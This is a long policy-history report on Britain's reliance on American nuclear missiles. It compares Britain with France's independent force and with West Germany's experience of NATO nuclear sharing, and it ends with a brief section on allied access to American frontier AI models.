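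Plesch sees Thatcher's support for Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence programme, which Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence officials strongly opposed, as an example of dependence limiting Britain's freedom. She supported the research, but in 1984 she also got Reagan to agree that any deployment would be a matter for negotiation. Two years later, at Reykjavik, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles. This would have left Britain without Trident, and Reagan had not consulted her. She flew to Camp David in November 1986 and got him to say publicly that he still supported the sale of Trident to Britain. This was a success, but she had used her influence to protect a missile supply that was itself supposed to give her influence.

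### Iraq

Tony Blair helped persuade George W. Bush to take the dispute over Iraqi weapons to the United Nations in 2002. He could not get a second resolution authorising war, and Britain sent about 46,000 military personnel anyway. The Americans wanted the political support more than the troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, said days before the invasion that the Americans could manage without British troops.

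Plesch links Britain's part in the war to the 2004 renewal of the 1958 agreement. He reasons that the Bush administration would not have renewed it unless it was sure it could rely on British support. He has no document showing such a condition, and the 1994 renewal counts against his argument, because the two governments were then quarrelling over the war in Bosnia. Dame Karen Pierce, another former ambassador, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that Bosnia was the last disagreement she could recall disrupting the whole relationship.

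Sir John Chilcot's official inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016 that Blair had overestimated his ability to influence American decisions. It found that ministers had worried about damage to vital areas of co-operation if Britain withheld its support. Those areas would include intelligence as well as nuclear weapons, so the finding is better evidence that ministers feared displeasing Washington in general than that they feared losing Trident. The inquiry also judged that holding out for British conditions would not have done fundamental or lasting harm to the relationship.

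### The quarrels of 2025–26

Donald Trump's second term brought disputes over Ukraine, tariffs and, later, his threats to take Greenland, but the sharpest quarrel with Britain was over Iran. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026 without consulting Britain, which had refused to let the Americans use its bases. Within days the British government allowed the Americans to use them for defensive purposes, and Trump publicly criticised Keir Starmer, according to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Adjusting to new realities* (2026). In April the two leaders were still discussing joint military options for the Strait of Hormuz (Defense News, *UK's Starmer and Trump discussed military options for Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

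Trump asked again in July to use British bases to attack Iran, as Andy Burnham was preparing to take office. Burnham said he would be "upfront" with him (South China Morning Post, *UK’s Burnham faces test as Trump seeks British bases for Iran attack*, 2026). Days later he kept Starmer's policy of allowing selected operations (i24NEWS, *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran*, 2026). Even so, in September Trump was again criticising Britain's stance and claiming that his war had saved London from a nuclear threat, a Greek news site reported (Χατζημιχάλης, *Τραμπ*, 2026).

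Britain gave way in part, but nothing public suggests that Trident was the reason. A parliamentary committee warned in March that Trump might use any leverage he had over allies who displeased him, and listed Trident maintenance among Britain's dependencies (Vibe 107.6's *UK and allies need to prepare to defend Europe without US*). The known American retaliation was Trump's opposition to the Chagos treaty, if that was retaliation.

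The base dispute also showed that Britain has leverage. Kwong argues that after a break in nuclear cooperation, Britain would probably restrict American access to bases such as Diego Garcia and Fairford. *Burden sharing* (Freer, Huminski and Rogers, 2026), by contrast, argues that the refusals weakened London's position in Washington, and that Britain should approve American use of key bases before a war starts. Britain would then give up the chance to refuse once it knew which war the bases were for, when its consent is worth most.

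### Why the evidence is hard to read

A government that fears losing its supply may give way before anyone threatens it. Ministers may not put an option on paper if they expect Washington to dislike it, so the absence of threats in the archives is weak evidence that dependence had no effect on British policy.

The records also open late. British departments normally release files after twenty years, though the wait was thirty for much of this history, and they can hold nuclear papers back for longer. Robb's account of 1973 appeared forty years later. The Chilcot inquiry made the record on Iraq unusually full, but the record on the Iran war contains little beyond public statements, which would probably not mention a private warning about missiles.

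No one can observe how Britain would have acted without the arrangement. Australia offers a partial comparison. It sent troops to both Vietnam and Iraq, although the United States supplied it with no nuclear weapons technology. An ally may follow Washington simply because it relies on American protection, or because it agrees with American policy. Britain and the United States had similar aims for most of the Cold War, and similar aims would produce both nuclear sharing and joint wars without either causing the other.

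The cases do not show that dependence either bought Britain broad influence in Washington or compelled it to follow American policy. Britain refused American requests over Vietnam, the Falklands and, at first, Iran while depending on American missiles. Its clearest successes in influencing Washington concerned the nuclear supply itself, and it had little effect on American decisions to go to war. The nuclear tie probably adds to a wider habit of deference, but how much is impossible to measure.

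### When leaders quarrel and laboratories do not

Defenders of the arrangement reply that officials, scientists and sailors keep working together whatever their leaders say. The House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee heard this repeatedly in Washington in January 2026, and found defence and intelligence ties resilient at the official level. Freer and colleagues report that British military and intelligence chiefs still called operational integration seamless during the Iran quarrel. Miller describes nuclear weapons as part of a "full ecosystem" that also includes intelligence, submarines, space and cyber operations. A president who cut off one part would risk damaging others that American forces use.

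This is good evidence that the exchange is durable, but weak evidence about Britain's influence. Scientists can compare warhead calculations without changing a president's mind about Iran. In 2025 Westmacott noted that Washington had not warned Britain before suspending military aid to Ukraine, even though Starmer had just visited Trump.

The protection also depends on who the officials are. Westmacott and Sir Nigel Sheinwald, another former ambassador, told the same hearing that the Trump administration was removing experienced people and imposing loyalty tests on institutions that had been apolitical. If that continues, the working relationships that survived earlier quarrels may become less reliable.

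### The warnings of Manning and Robertson

Sir David Manning, who advised Blair on foreign policy before the Iraq war and then served as ambassador in Washington, was an unlikely person to raise the possibility of an American cut-off. He did so before the Lords committee on 5 March 2025, saying it had been "inconceivable until six weeks ago". Pressed later in the hearing, he said he saw no reason to panic and no sign that Trump was threatening the nuclear agreement. He also pointed out that if the arrangement gave the Americans leverage, they had a reason to keep it going.

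Manning also complained that the hope of an American rescue had produced an "alibi mentality", which had made Britain lazy about looking elsewhere. Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary-general, made a similar point when he launched the committee's report in April 2026. He said in Chatham House's *Lord Robertson* (2026) that Britain's "naïve belief" that the United States would always be there had diminished the country's own capabilities, and that its high level of military dependence was "no longer tenable". Both men were describing neglect more than obedience, and neglect can reduce a country's freedom even if its supplier never asks for anything.

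Dombey quotes Robertson's phrase to argue for a break with the American nuclear programme, but Robertson was talking about military dependence as a whole. His committee saw no imminent threat to British access and warned that a drastic separation would leave Britain less safe. It asked instead for a costed plan to raise defence spending and strengthen the British arms industry.

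## What did France gain and pay by building its own force?

France had an economy of about Britain's size and faced the same Soviet threat, but decided to build its own missiles as well as its own warheads. It turned towards nuclear weapons in 1954. NonPro Archive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964) attributes this change to the discovery of large uranium deposits. Defeat in Indochina that year, and American pressure over Suez two years later, gave French governments further reasons to want a bomb. Preparations for a first test were well advanced when Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958.

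### Why de Gaulle refused Polaris

John F. Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on similar terms as soon as the Nassau talks ended. According to CVCE, an archive on European integration, the French ambassador reported that Kennedy saw the offer as an "opening" for discussion. De Gaulle rejected it at a press conference on 14 January 1963 (reprinted in von Merkatz, 1964, *Political union of Europe*).

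He began with his doubts about American protection. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it could defend Europe at little risk to itself. Now that the Soviet Union could devastate America, he said, nobody could tell "whether, where, when, how and to what extent" the Americans would use their weapons to defend Europe.

He also had the practical objection that the missiles would come without warheads, and France had neither hydrogen warheads to put on them nor submarines to launch them. He expected France to have its own missiles by the time it had both. Dombey writes that de Gaulle was offered "the same deal" as Britain, but it was worth much more to Britain, which already had the hydrogen bomb and was receiving American help with warheads under the 1958 agreement.

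De Gaulle also saw little value in the supreme national interests proviso. He accepted that France could in theory take its forces back in an emergency, but asked how it would do so in "the unparalleled moments of nuclear apocalypse". Withdrawing one part of a combined force might also paralyse the rest. This is a good argument against the mixed-crew force that George Ball wanted, but a weaker one against the arrangement Britain ended up with, in which London kept command. In January 1963, nobody knew which version would prevail.

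### The veto on British entry to the Common Market

At his 1963 press conference, de Gaulle rejected Polaris, the multilateral force and British membership of the European Economic Community (Steininger, *Grossbritannien und de Gaulle*, 1996). In his answer on membership, he never mentioned Nassau and spoke mostly about farm prices, Britain's cheap food imports and its trade with the Commonwealth (CVCE, *Press conference held by General de Gaulle*, 1963).

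Two remarks in it nevertheless point to the American connection. De Gaulle praised the six existing members because none was "bound abroad by any particular political or military accord", which was not true of Britain. He also warned that a larger community would become "a colossal Atlantic community under American dependence and direction". Macmillan had bought American missiles less than four weeks earlier, which gave de Gaulle a recent example of what he meant.

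The Nassau missile deal probably did not cause de Gaulle's veto of British entry to the European Economic Community. He had already told Macmillan at Rambouillet, days before the Nassau conference, that he doubted Britain was ready to join, and French farmers had a great deal to lose from the terms Britain wanted. The deal made the veto easier to justify. Britain remained outside the community until 1973, but the deal was only a small part of the reason.

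### Bombers, silos and submarines

| Stage | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test | October 1952 | February 1960 |
| Nuclear bombers in service | 1955 | 1964 |
| First successful hydrogen bomb test | November 1957 | August 1968 |
| Land-based ballistic missile of its own | None; cancelled Blue Streak in 1960 | 1971 |
| First missile submarine patrol | June 1968, with American missiles | January 1972, with French missiles |
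| Several warheads on each submarine missile | 1968 | 1985 |

France started its submarine patrols less than four years after Britain, although its first nuclear test had come more than seven years later. But the early French missiles were much less capable than Polaris. Each carried a single heavy warhead. In 1973 Robert Galley, the armed forces minister, told the Americans that short range was the submarines' main weakness, according to a record published by the State Department. The eighteen missiles that France kept in silos in Provence were vulnerable to attack. Henry Kissinger told Galley that 38 Soviet missiles would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them unless France had warning. France dismantled the silo missiles in 1996.

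France also had to pay for facilities that Britain could do without. It built a large plant at Pierrelatte to enrich uranium for weapons, whereas Britain could barter for enriched uranium. France carried out 210 nuclear tests to Britain's 45, first in Algeria and then in Polynesia, where the tests exposed islanders to fallout.

France had some outside help, although de Gaulle claimed that it had begun its work "without any outside help whatsoever". Its first bombers relied on a dozen American tanker aircraft to refuel them on the way to the Soviet Union. French weapons scientists may also have needed a hint from Britain to build the hydrogen bomb. Pierre Billaud, one of them, later recounted that Sir William Cook, who had led the British hydrogen bomb work, let the French know in 1967 which of their ideas was right.

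### What Washington refused in the 1960s

The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (April 1964) barred any American help that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French warheads or strategic missiles. The ban covered government exchanges, equipment sales and dealings between companies. It exempted countries whose forces were assigned to NATO and followed its targeting plans "except when supreme national interests were at stake". Officials had taken these terms from Britain's promise at Nassau, so the exemption covered Britain but not France.

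Dean Rusk interpreted the order fairly narrowly. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, he wrote that the United States should take equal care to avoid denying France things that would not help its nuclear force. The United States did restrict computers, however. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, describe letters between the two governments that ruled out the use of advanced American computers in French weapons design. The French government responded to its difficulties in buying computers with the Plan Calcul of 1966, a costly and largely unsuccessful attempt to create a national computer industry.

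### How "negative guidance" worked

Richard Nixon reversed the policy and helped France because he could not stop the French force and preferred it to be effective. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the help in "The Covert French Connection", a 1989 article in Foreign Policy. Ullman dated it from 1973, but documents released in 2011 put the start in 1970–71, according to History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011).

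The first exchanges concerned missiles. In August 1973, John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, listed the results to Galley. American engineers had helped the French to bond solid fuel to its casing, stop high-pressure tanks from corroding and improve unreliable gyroscopes. A drifting gyroscope could force a submarine to take its position from the stars, and an enemy might find it when it surfaced to do so. The Americans also described Soviet missile defences, about which the French had known very little.

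Warheads were harder because the law restricted the sharing of American design information. At the same meeting, Kissinger suggested that the French describe what they were doing and the Americans criticise it. If French scientists were considering three designs, an American could tell them that one was wrong and another too complicated, without showing them an American drawing. The French could then drop work on those two designs and the associated tests.

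In September 1973 Galley asked the Americans for exactly this. His top priority was help in choosing among three designs for the first stage of a warhead, and he offered to show them all of France's atomic data in return. Scowcroft (1973), in *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, told Kissinger that this help would save the French more time and money than anything else on offer. But James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, was reluctant to go further without instructions. Telling a scientist which of three ideas works conveys design information, even if the adviser supplies nothing else.

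The amount of guidance on warheads that the French received is uncertain. Ullman's interviews and the memoirs of Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the French president from 1974, indicate that the method was used, but the American papers are better evidence that officials planned and argued about it than that they used it. Kissinger advised Gerald Ford in 1975, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, to leave out warhead design because it would require approval by Congress. Ford agreed to wider help with missiles, and in *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* he allowed advice on releasing several warheads from one missile, but not on sending them to separate targets.

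Ullman thought the programme had "almost certainly" broken American law. The White House replied that it was lawful under a 1961 agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Ullman contrasted it with the British programme, in which Washington and London routinely exchanged weapon designs. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais finds no sign that Washington ever supplied a warhead design or anything else France could not have developed by itself. Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, made a similar judgement in 1976, estimating in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford* that timely help could save France up to three to five years and considerable expense.

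### What Washington wanted in return

Nixon told President Georges Pompidou in June 1973 that his offer carried no "political price", according to the Office of the Historian's *France, 1973–1976*. Two months later Kissinger was planning to use the offer to divide the Europeans during his quarrel with them over the Year of Europe. "We must break up the Europeans. And the French are essential," he told Schlesinger and Foster, according to another State Department record. He wanted to appear to help Galley while giving him only "tidbits". He also hoped to alarm the British by putting France on the same footing as them, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'French Nuclear Discussion'* (1973).

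The Americans had less selfish aims too. Kissinger feared that a failed nuclear programme might bring a neutralist government to power in Paris. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 299* (1975) offered help with underground testing partly to keep France from testing in the atmosphere. In 1976 Kissinger recommended selling France a powerful computer for weapons research, hoping the sale would make France more cooperative on nuclear export controls (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*).

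Washington did not demand that France rejoin NATO's military command, which de Gaulle had left in 1966, but it did vary how much help it gave. The Pentagon slowed its help in 1974 after France broke ranks at an energy conference, and in February 1975 Kissinger proposed to "dribble this out so we look forthcoming but maintain control and leverage". France could wait because it could already maintain its force, so a delay only made improvements later or more expensive. A delay would be harder for Britain, which depends on the US base at Kings Bay to service its Trident missiles.

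### What each country paid

The two governments count nuclear spending differently, so any comparison is rough.

| Period | Britain, share of defence spending | France, share of defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Less than 2 per cent, 1963–72 | Roughly a quarter at the peak, 1967–68 |
| 2020s | About 6 per cent for Trident in 2023; nearly a fifth on a wider count | About 13 per cent, planned for 2024–30 |

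In the 1960s Britain's Polaris programme cost £330 million, out of total defence spending of about £20 billion. That figure leaves out the V-bombers and everything Britain had spent earlier on its bomb. France's whole nuclear effort took about half of all military equipment spending at its peak. The French effort cost around 1 per cent of national income, compared with 0.1 per cent for Polaris. This tenfold gap exaggerates the saving from buying American, because France was paying for bombers, silos, submarines, an enrichment plant and a test site all at once, but it is too large to be only a result of what each figure includes.

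The 6 per cent figure for the 2020s comes from Chatham House, which warns that changes in how Britain classifies nuclear spending make Trident's cost hard to identify. The wider British count includes attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons, and the heavy cost of building the Dreadnoughts and rebuilding Aldermaston. The French figure comes from the current military spending law, which reserves about €54 billion out of €413 billion for deterrence, and it mostly excludes attack submarines. France probably still spends a larger share of its budget on its deterrent, but the gap is much smaller than it was. Missiles are only part of the cost, and Britain has to pay for submarines and warheads whoever makes the missiles.

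### What each could do alone

Tertrais writes that France remained more independent than Britain technically, industrially and operationally. He is clearly right about technology and industry. France designs, builds, tests and services its own submarine missiles, and it could keep replacing them if American help ended. It also has a second nuclear weapon, a cruise missile carried by Rafale fighters, whereas Britain has relied on Trident alone since it retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998. The operational claim is more doubtful, since Britain has operational independence too.

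French independence is also incomplete. In 1973 Galley said that France could manage everything except early warning of an attack. Some of the Rafales fly from an aircraft carrier that uses American catapults.

Building its own force also let France decide what the force was for. Britain built Chevaline to get past Moscow's defences. When Galley heard that no other Soviet city would be defended, he asked, "Why aim at defended cities?" It is less certain that nuclear independence gave France a freer foreign policy. France opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003 while Britain joined it, but Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, opposed it too.

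### Could Britain turn to France?

On 10 July 2025 Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron signed the Northwood Declaration. It states that the two countries' nuclear forces remain independent but can be co-ordinated, and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both countries. It also set up a steering group of senior officials to co-ordinate policy, capabilities and operations. The declaration does not provide for either country to supply the other with missiles or warheads.

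Macron went further in March 2026 with a policy he called "forward deterrence". France would enlarge its arsenal, let European allies take part in its nuclear exercises and station nuclear-capable aircraft in their countries for limited periods. It would not share the decision to use the weapons, the planning or the execution. *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne* recalls that the founders of the French force saw it as a means of securing the country's autonomy. France still offers allies only what is compatible with that autonomy.

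*Rebuilding the ladder*, a 2026 report from the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, recommends that Britain build on this by taking a more direct part in the "Poker" exercises, in which the French air force rehearses a nuclear raid. It describes fears of American abandonment as exaggerated and, unlike Dombey, does not propose that France replace the United States. Dombey suggests that France could share its knowledge of submarine missiles, cruise missiles and aircraft.

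Chatham House thinks buying French missiles could be quicker than developing British ones, if they could be made to work in British submarines, but notes that Britain would still depend on an ally. Marine Le Pen, the French nationalist leader, strongly opposes sharing the deterrent, and France elects a new president in 2027. France has so far been reluctant even to accept money from its neighbours, in case they expected a say in return.

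Engineering is also a serious obstacle. France's M51 missile is about 20 centimetres wider than Trident II and would not fit the launch tubes of the Dreadnought submarines, which Britain is already building. Unless Britain rebuilt the Dreadnoughts' missile compartments, it would have to wait for their successors, which it does not expect to need until the 2060s. British engineers would also have to adapt the Astraea warhead to the French missile, within the limits that the 1958 agreement sets on sharing American information.

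## Has shared access ever persuaded an ally to forgo nuclear weapons?

The United States offered Britain bombs in exchange for restraint only once, in 1949, and nothing came of it. Britain and France had both tested their own weapons before the United States offered them Polaris. West Germany is therefore the best test of whether access can persuade an ally not to build nuclear weapons. It had the industry to make a bomb and had promised not to. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a jointly owned fleet of nuclear missiles, partly to make sure West Germany kept that promise.

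### The promise of 1954

West Germany renounced the production of nuclear weapons at conferences in London and Paris in 1954, in return for regaining its sovereignty. In *Atomic Assurance*, a study of American alliances, Lanoszka (2018) points out that the promise covered only weapons made on West German territory. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, later told John F. Kennedy that the promise was binding only as long as circumstances stayed the same.

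In July 1956 the New York Times reported a plan to cut the US Army by a third, and that autumn Adenauer wrote that American troops would probably leave Germany within four years. His fear was reasonable. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) describes how successive American governments hoped to build up France and West Germany and bring their own soldiers home. Adenauer then took advantage of the territorial limit by having West Germany join France and Italy in a project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power.

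American officials never found firm evidence of a later Franco-German weapons project, but they kept worrying about one. Lyndon Johnson told Harold Wilson in December 1964 that some German teenager might be a "little Hitler" in three years. According to Lanoszka, West German leaders sometimes exploited this fear by hinting that their successors might want a bomb.

### A fleet that nobody could use alone

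The American answer was the Multilateral Force, which officials first announced to NATO in December 1960. The Nassau statement gave such a force as the purpose of supplying Polaris but did not define it. By early 1963 the Americans had settled on 25 surface ships carrying eight Polaris missiles each. The ships would probably be redesigned freighters, owned by NATO or by the members that paid for them, according to *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press. Each ship would have a crew from several countries.

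The Americans preferred surface ships to submarines because they would be cheaper to run and ready sooner. European critics thought the surface ships would be easy to sink. Kennedy was less sure, because the search for the Anzoátegui, a hijacked Venezuelan freighter, had just shown how hard it could be to follow a ship at sea.

He also approved a rule of unanimity for firing the missiles, according to Bundy's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). If Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and NATO's commander had wanted to fire, either Bonn or Washington could have blocked the launch. But the American veto mattered far more than anyone else's, because the United States could still have used the rest of its arsenal if Bonn refused.

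The fleet could fire only if the United States was willing to fight a nuclear war, so it gave allies no protection against American hesitation. If the United States was willing, it already had plenty of missiles of its own. Robert McNamara told Kai-Uwe von Hassel, the West German defence minister, that the force would replace some American weapons rather than add to them, with the Germans helping to pay. Kennedy suspected that the West Germans might lose interest once they saw "how little they were getting for their money".

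Bonn nevertheless became the plan's only firm supporter. It wanted to tie American nuclear weapons to Europe's defence and to avoid ranking below Britain and France. According to a State Department record of talks with the British in December 1964, von Hassel also told McNamara that his government feared parts of its own public would demand more if it had no share in the force.

Some Europeans hoped that the American veto would eventually disappear. Washington encouraged them by saying it would reconsider the rules if Europe ever united under one political authority. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, thought this would mislead the Germans and wanted a clear statement that the veto would stay. George Ball replied that such a statement would help de Gaulle's supporters.

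### The destroyer and the British alternative

In July 1963 Kennedy asked for a study of an experimental ship with a mixed crew (Bundy, 1963, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 253*). The US Navy ran the trial on the destroyer USS Claude V. Ricketts from June 1964 to the end of 1965. About half the crew were American, and the rest were from West Germany, Italy, Greece, Britain, the Netherlands and Turkey. The secretary of the navy called the trial a success. It showed that sailors from seven countries could run a warship together, but it did not settle the harder problem of whether their governments could agree to fire a nuclear missile.

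Wilson's new government disliked the fleet and proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead. Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, lists five parts:

- most of Britain's V-bombers
- Britain's Polaris submarines
- at least as many American Polaris submarines
- a jointly owned element with mixed crews, for allies without nuclear weapons
- whatever France chose to contribute

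Britain would contribute about a third of the force's power. Patrick Gordon Walker, the foreign secretary, argued that the plan would make the Germans equal, because equality depended on who controlled the weapons, not on who sailed the ships. Ball replied that the Germans would still be in a separate class unless Britain also joined the mixed crews. Read (1964) reports in *Untitled Read-Out for State Department of Johnson-Wilson Conversation* that Johnson responded positively to the plan but left it to the British to win over Bonn. Alberque writes that Johnson knew the idea was unworkable, since whatever suited Bonn would be unacceptable to London.

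Moscow objected to both plans. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told Dean Rusk on 5 December 1964 that giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons in this way would be a "hostile act". The Soviet ambassador had earlier predicted that the Germans would first replace unanimity with majority voting, which would remove the American veto. This fear was probably sincere. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Nikita Khrushchev started the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared that West Germany would get nuclear weapons.

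De Gaulle at first thought the fleet was a good way to stop the Germans from building their own nuclear force. He later campaigned against it because it would strengthen American leadership in Europe and draw West Germany away from France.

Johnson stopped pushing for the fleet on 17 December 1964, when he told his officials in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) not to press any ally for a binding agreement or give the impression that the United States was in a hurry. He still wanted an agreement, which he said in the same order would greatly reduce the danger of a "separate nuclear adventure by the Germans". But he would no longer use American influence to get one, and both the fleet and the British alternative faded during 1965. Franz Josef Strauss, a former West German defence minister, joked that the British had invented their plan to sink the fleet.

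### What West Germany got instead

| Arrangement | Who owns the weapons | Who must agree to use them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Force | The participating allies together | All of them, including the United States | Abandoned |
| Atlantic Nuclear Force | Mostly Britain and the United States | The United States, with a share of control for the others | Abandoned |
| American bombs on allied aircraft | The United States | The American president, and the ally whose pilots fly | In use since the 1950s |
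| Nuclear Planning Group | It has no weapons | It does not decide on launches | Created in 1966 |

The United States had already been sharing nuclear weapons in a more modest way. Since the 1950s it had kept bombs and warheads in Europe under American guard, for allied aircraft and missiles to carry in a war. Allied crews trained with the equipment, and an ally could refuse to fly a mission, but its crews could not arm a weapon until the American president had released it.

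McNamara proposed in 1965 that allies also be consulted. A group of defence ministers began discussing targets, Soviet forces and the likely results of a nuclear war, and NATO made the group permanent as the Nuclear Planning Group in December 1966. One of its purposes was to prevent new nuclear arsenals in Europe, especially a West German one, according to *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence*. Officials called consultation the "software" solution, in contrast to the "hardware" of a shared fleet. Lanoszka considers the outcome a defeat for West Germany, which got information and a chance to give its views but no part in the decision to fire.

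The United States proposed the Multilateral Force, a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, to keep West Germany from building a bomb. The plan's failure made possible the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had the same purpose. In October 1965, Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, saw that Moscow might tolerate NATO's existing arrangements if Washington gave up the fleet. The two governments eventually drafted the treaty on roughly that basis.

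West Germany bargained hard before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It got an initial term of 25 years instead of an indefinite one, and inspections by the European atomic agency instead of direct inspections that might have let Soviet officials into its plants. Washington also accepted that a future European federation could inherit British or French weapons. West Germany signed in November 1969 and ratified in 1975. By then it could enrich uranium and extract plutonium, so it still had the means to make nuclear weapons.

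### Why did West Germany stay non-nuclear?

Several scholars prefer American pressure as the explanation. Francis Gavin, a historian of American nuclear policy, ranks stopping the spread of nuclear weapons alongside containing the Soviet Union as an aim of American strategy. Trachtenberg argues that in 1963 Washington used its influence to get Adenauer replaced by the friendlier Ludwig Erhard. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), concludes that security guarantees may not be enough and that a protector may also have to threaten to leave. He relies partly on a February 1968 meeting where Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told a senior West German politician that building a bomb would tear the alliance apart and might get West Germany destroyed.

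Lanoszka disputes much of this. Adenauer's party had already agreed after the 1961 election that he would step down. The politician Rostow warned did not mention the threat in his report to Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger, who never signed the treaty. The Americans also struggled to get smaller concessions from Bonn. West Germany had promised to offset the cost of American troops by buying American weapons, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement it paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion due.

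Lanoszka is more convincing about particular threats than about pressure in general. Kiesinger and Egon Bahr, the main adviser to Kiesinger's successor, Willy Brandt, did not need to be threatened to see the limits on West Germany's choices. Kiesinger admitted that in the end there was nothing one could do against a superpower, and Bahr wrote in 1968 that West Germany could not risk standing alone against its allies.

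West Germany chose when to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed within weeks because he wanted better relations with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders saw the treaty as a test of his sincerity. According to an American document from the period, the "absence of pressure" reduced German resistance.

Protection by American troops probably mattered most. Reports that they might leave had set off the project of 1956–58, and six American divisions were stationed in West Germany during the 1960s. Lanoszka thinks that without NATO, West Germany might have had a full weapons programme. Consultation made the outcome easier to accept but was too weak to have decided it. Shared ownership cannot explain the outcome, because West Germany never received it. Lanoszka also concludes that Bonn did not really intend to build a bomb in the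 1960s. If so, the danger was exaggerated and the Multilateral Force was an expensive way to address it.

Italy fitted a cruiser with four launch tubes for Polaris missiles but never got the missiles. It then began developing its own missile, which it gave up when it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What comparisons of many countries find

Bleek and Lorber (2013) found that countries with a security guarantee were significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a case study of South Korea with a statistical comparison of many countries. The comparison is needed because one country's experience cannot show whether alliances usually prevent proliferation.

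The raw numbers look less encouraging. Lanoszka counts about thirty countries that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. Ladha's *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (2017) finds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all took some steps towards a bomb despite American guarantees. But the United States tends to protect countries that face dangerous enemies, which are also the countries with the most reason to want a bomb, and a simple count cannot allow for this. Most of these allies also stopped. Dalton (2026) calls the American record of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons remarkably effective.

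The South Korean case shows that a protector can both stop a nuclear weapons programme and provoke one. In the mid-1970s, the United States pressed South Korea to drop its weapons work and ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jimmy Carter then planned to withdraw American ground troops, and fears of a South Korean bomb returned. Lanoszka concludes that it is easier to prevent an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to end it, and that economic and technological dependence gives a protector better leverage than threatening to leave.

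These studies are about promises of defence, often backed by troops, and do not isolate the effect of giving an ally a share in the weapons. Sorg's doctoral dissertation finds evidence that the United States stations nuclear weapons abroad to reassure allies, but that the weapons do not necessarily make the allies' citizens feel better protected.

### American bombs on British aircraft

The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*. In 2025 Britain decided to carry American bombs again, as it had during part of the Cold War, this time on F-35A aircraft. Luke Pollard told Parliament that November that Britain would use "US sovereign weaponry", so the US president would have to release the bombs. Britain will keep Trident, so it is not giving up its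 own nuclear weapons in return.

This kind of sharing has never settled doubts about American protection among countries without their own nuclear weapons. Germany has hosted American nuclear weapons since the 1950s, yet a 1978 State Department paper, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, warned that West Germany "may never be wholly satisfied with American nuclear guarantees" and would need regular reassurance. Zajec (2026) reports that since 2024, fear of abandonment by the United States has revived discussion of national arsenals in Poland, the Nordic countries and some German circles.

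## How dependable has allied access to American frontier AI been?

By 2026 allies also had reason to doubt that the US was a dependable supplier of frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies make the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Britain has usually had good access to them but has never had a right to it, and the US government restricted that access twice in 2026.

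### What an ally can have

Most foreign users have hosted access. They use a model over a network, while its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on computers the supplier controls. For example, a London law firm that uses Claude to check contracts sends the text to those computers and gets an answer back. The firm needs no special permission, but it can no longer use the model if the supplier closes the connection.

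A government can also test models before their release. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) to do this in 2023, and the leading companies have voluntarily let it examine unreleased models. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), AISI has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body and helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. Early testing gives a government advance notice of what a model can do, but doesn't entitle anyone in the country to use it afterwards.

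Some models are too useful to attackers to be sold to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic supplies it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software. These partners can use it to search their own code for flaws before criminals find them. Anthropic sells Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to everyone.

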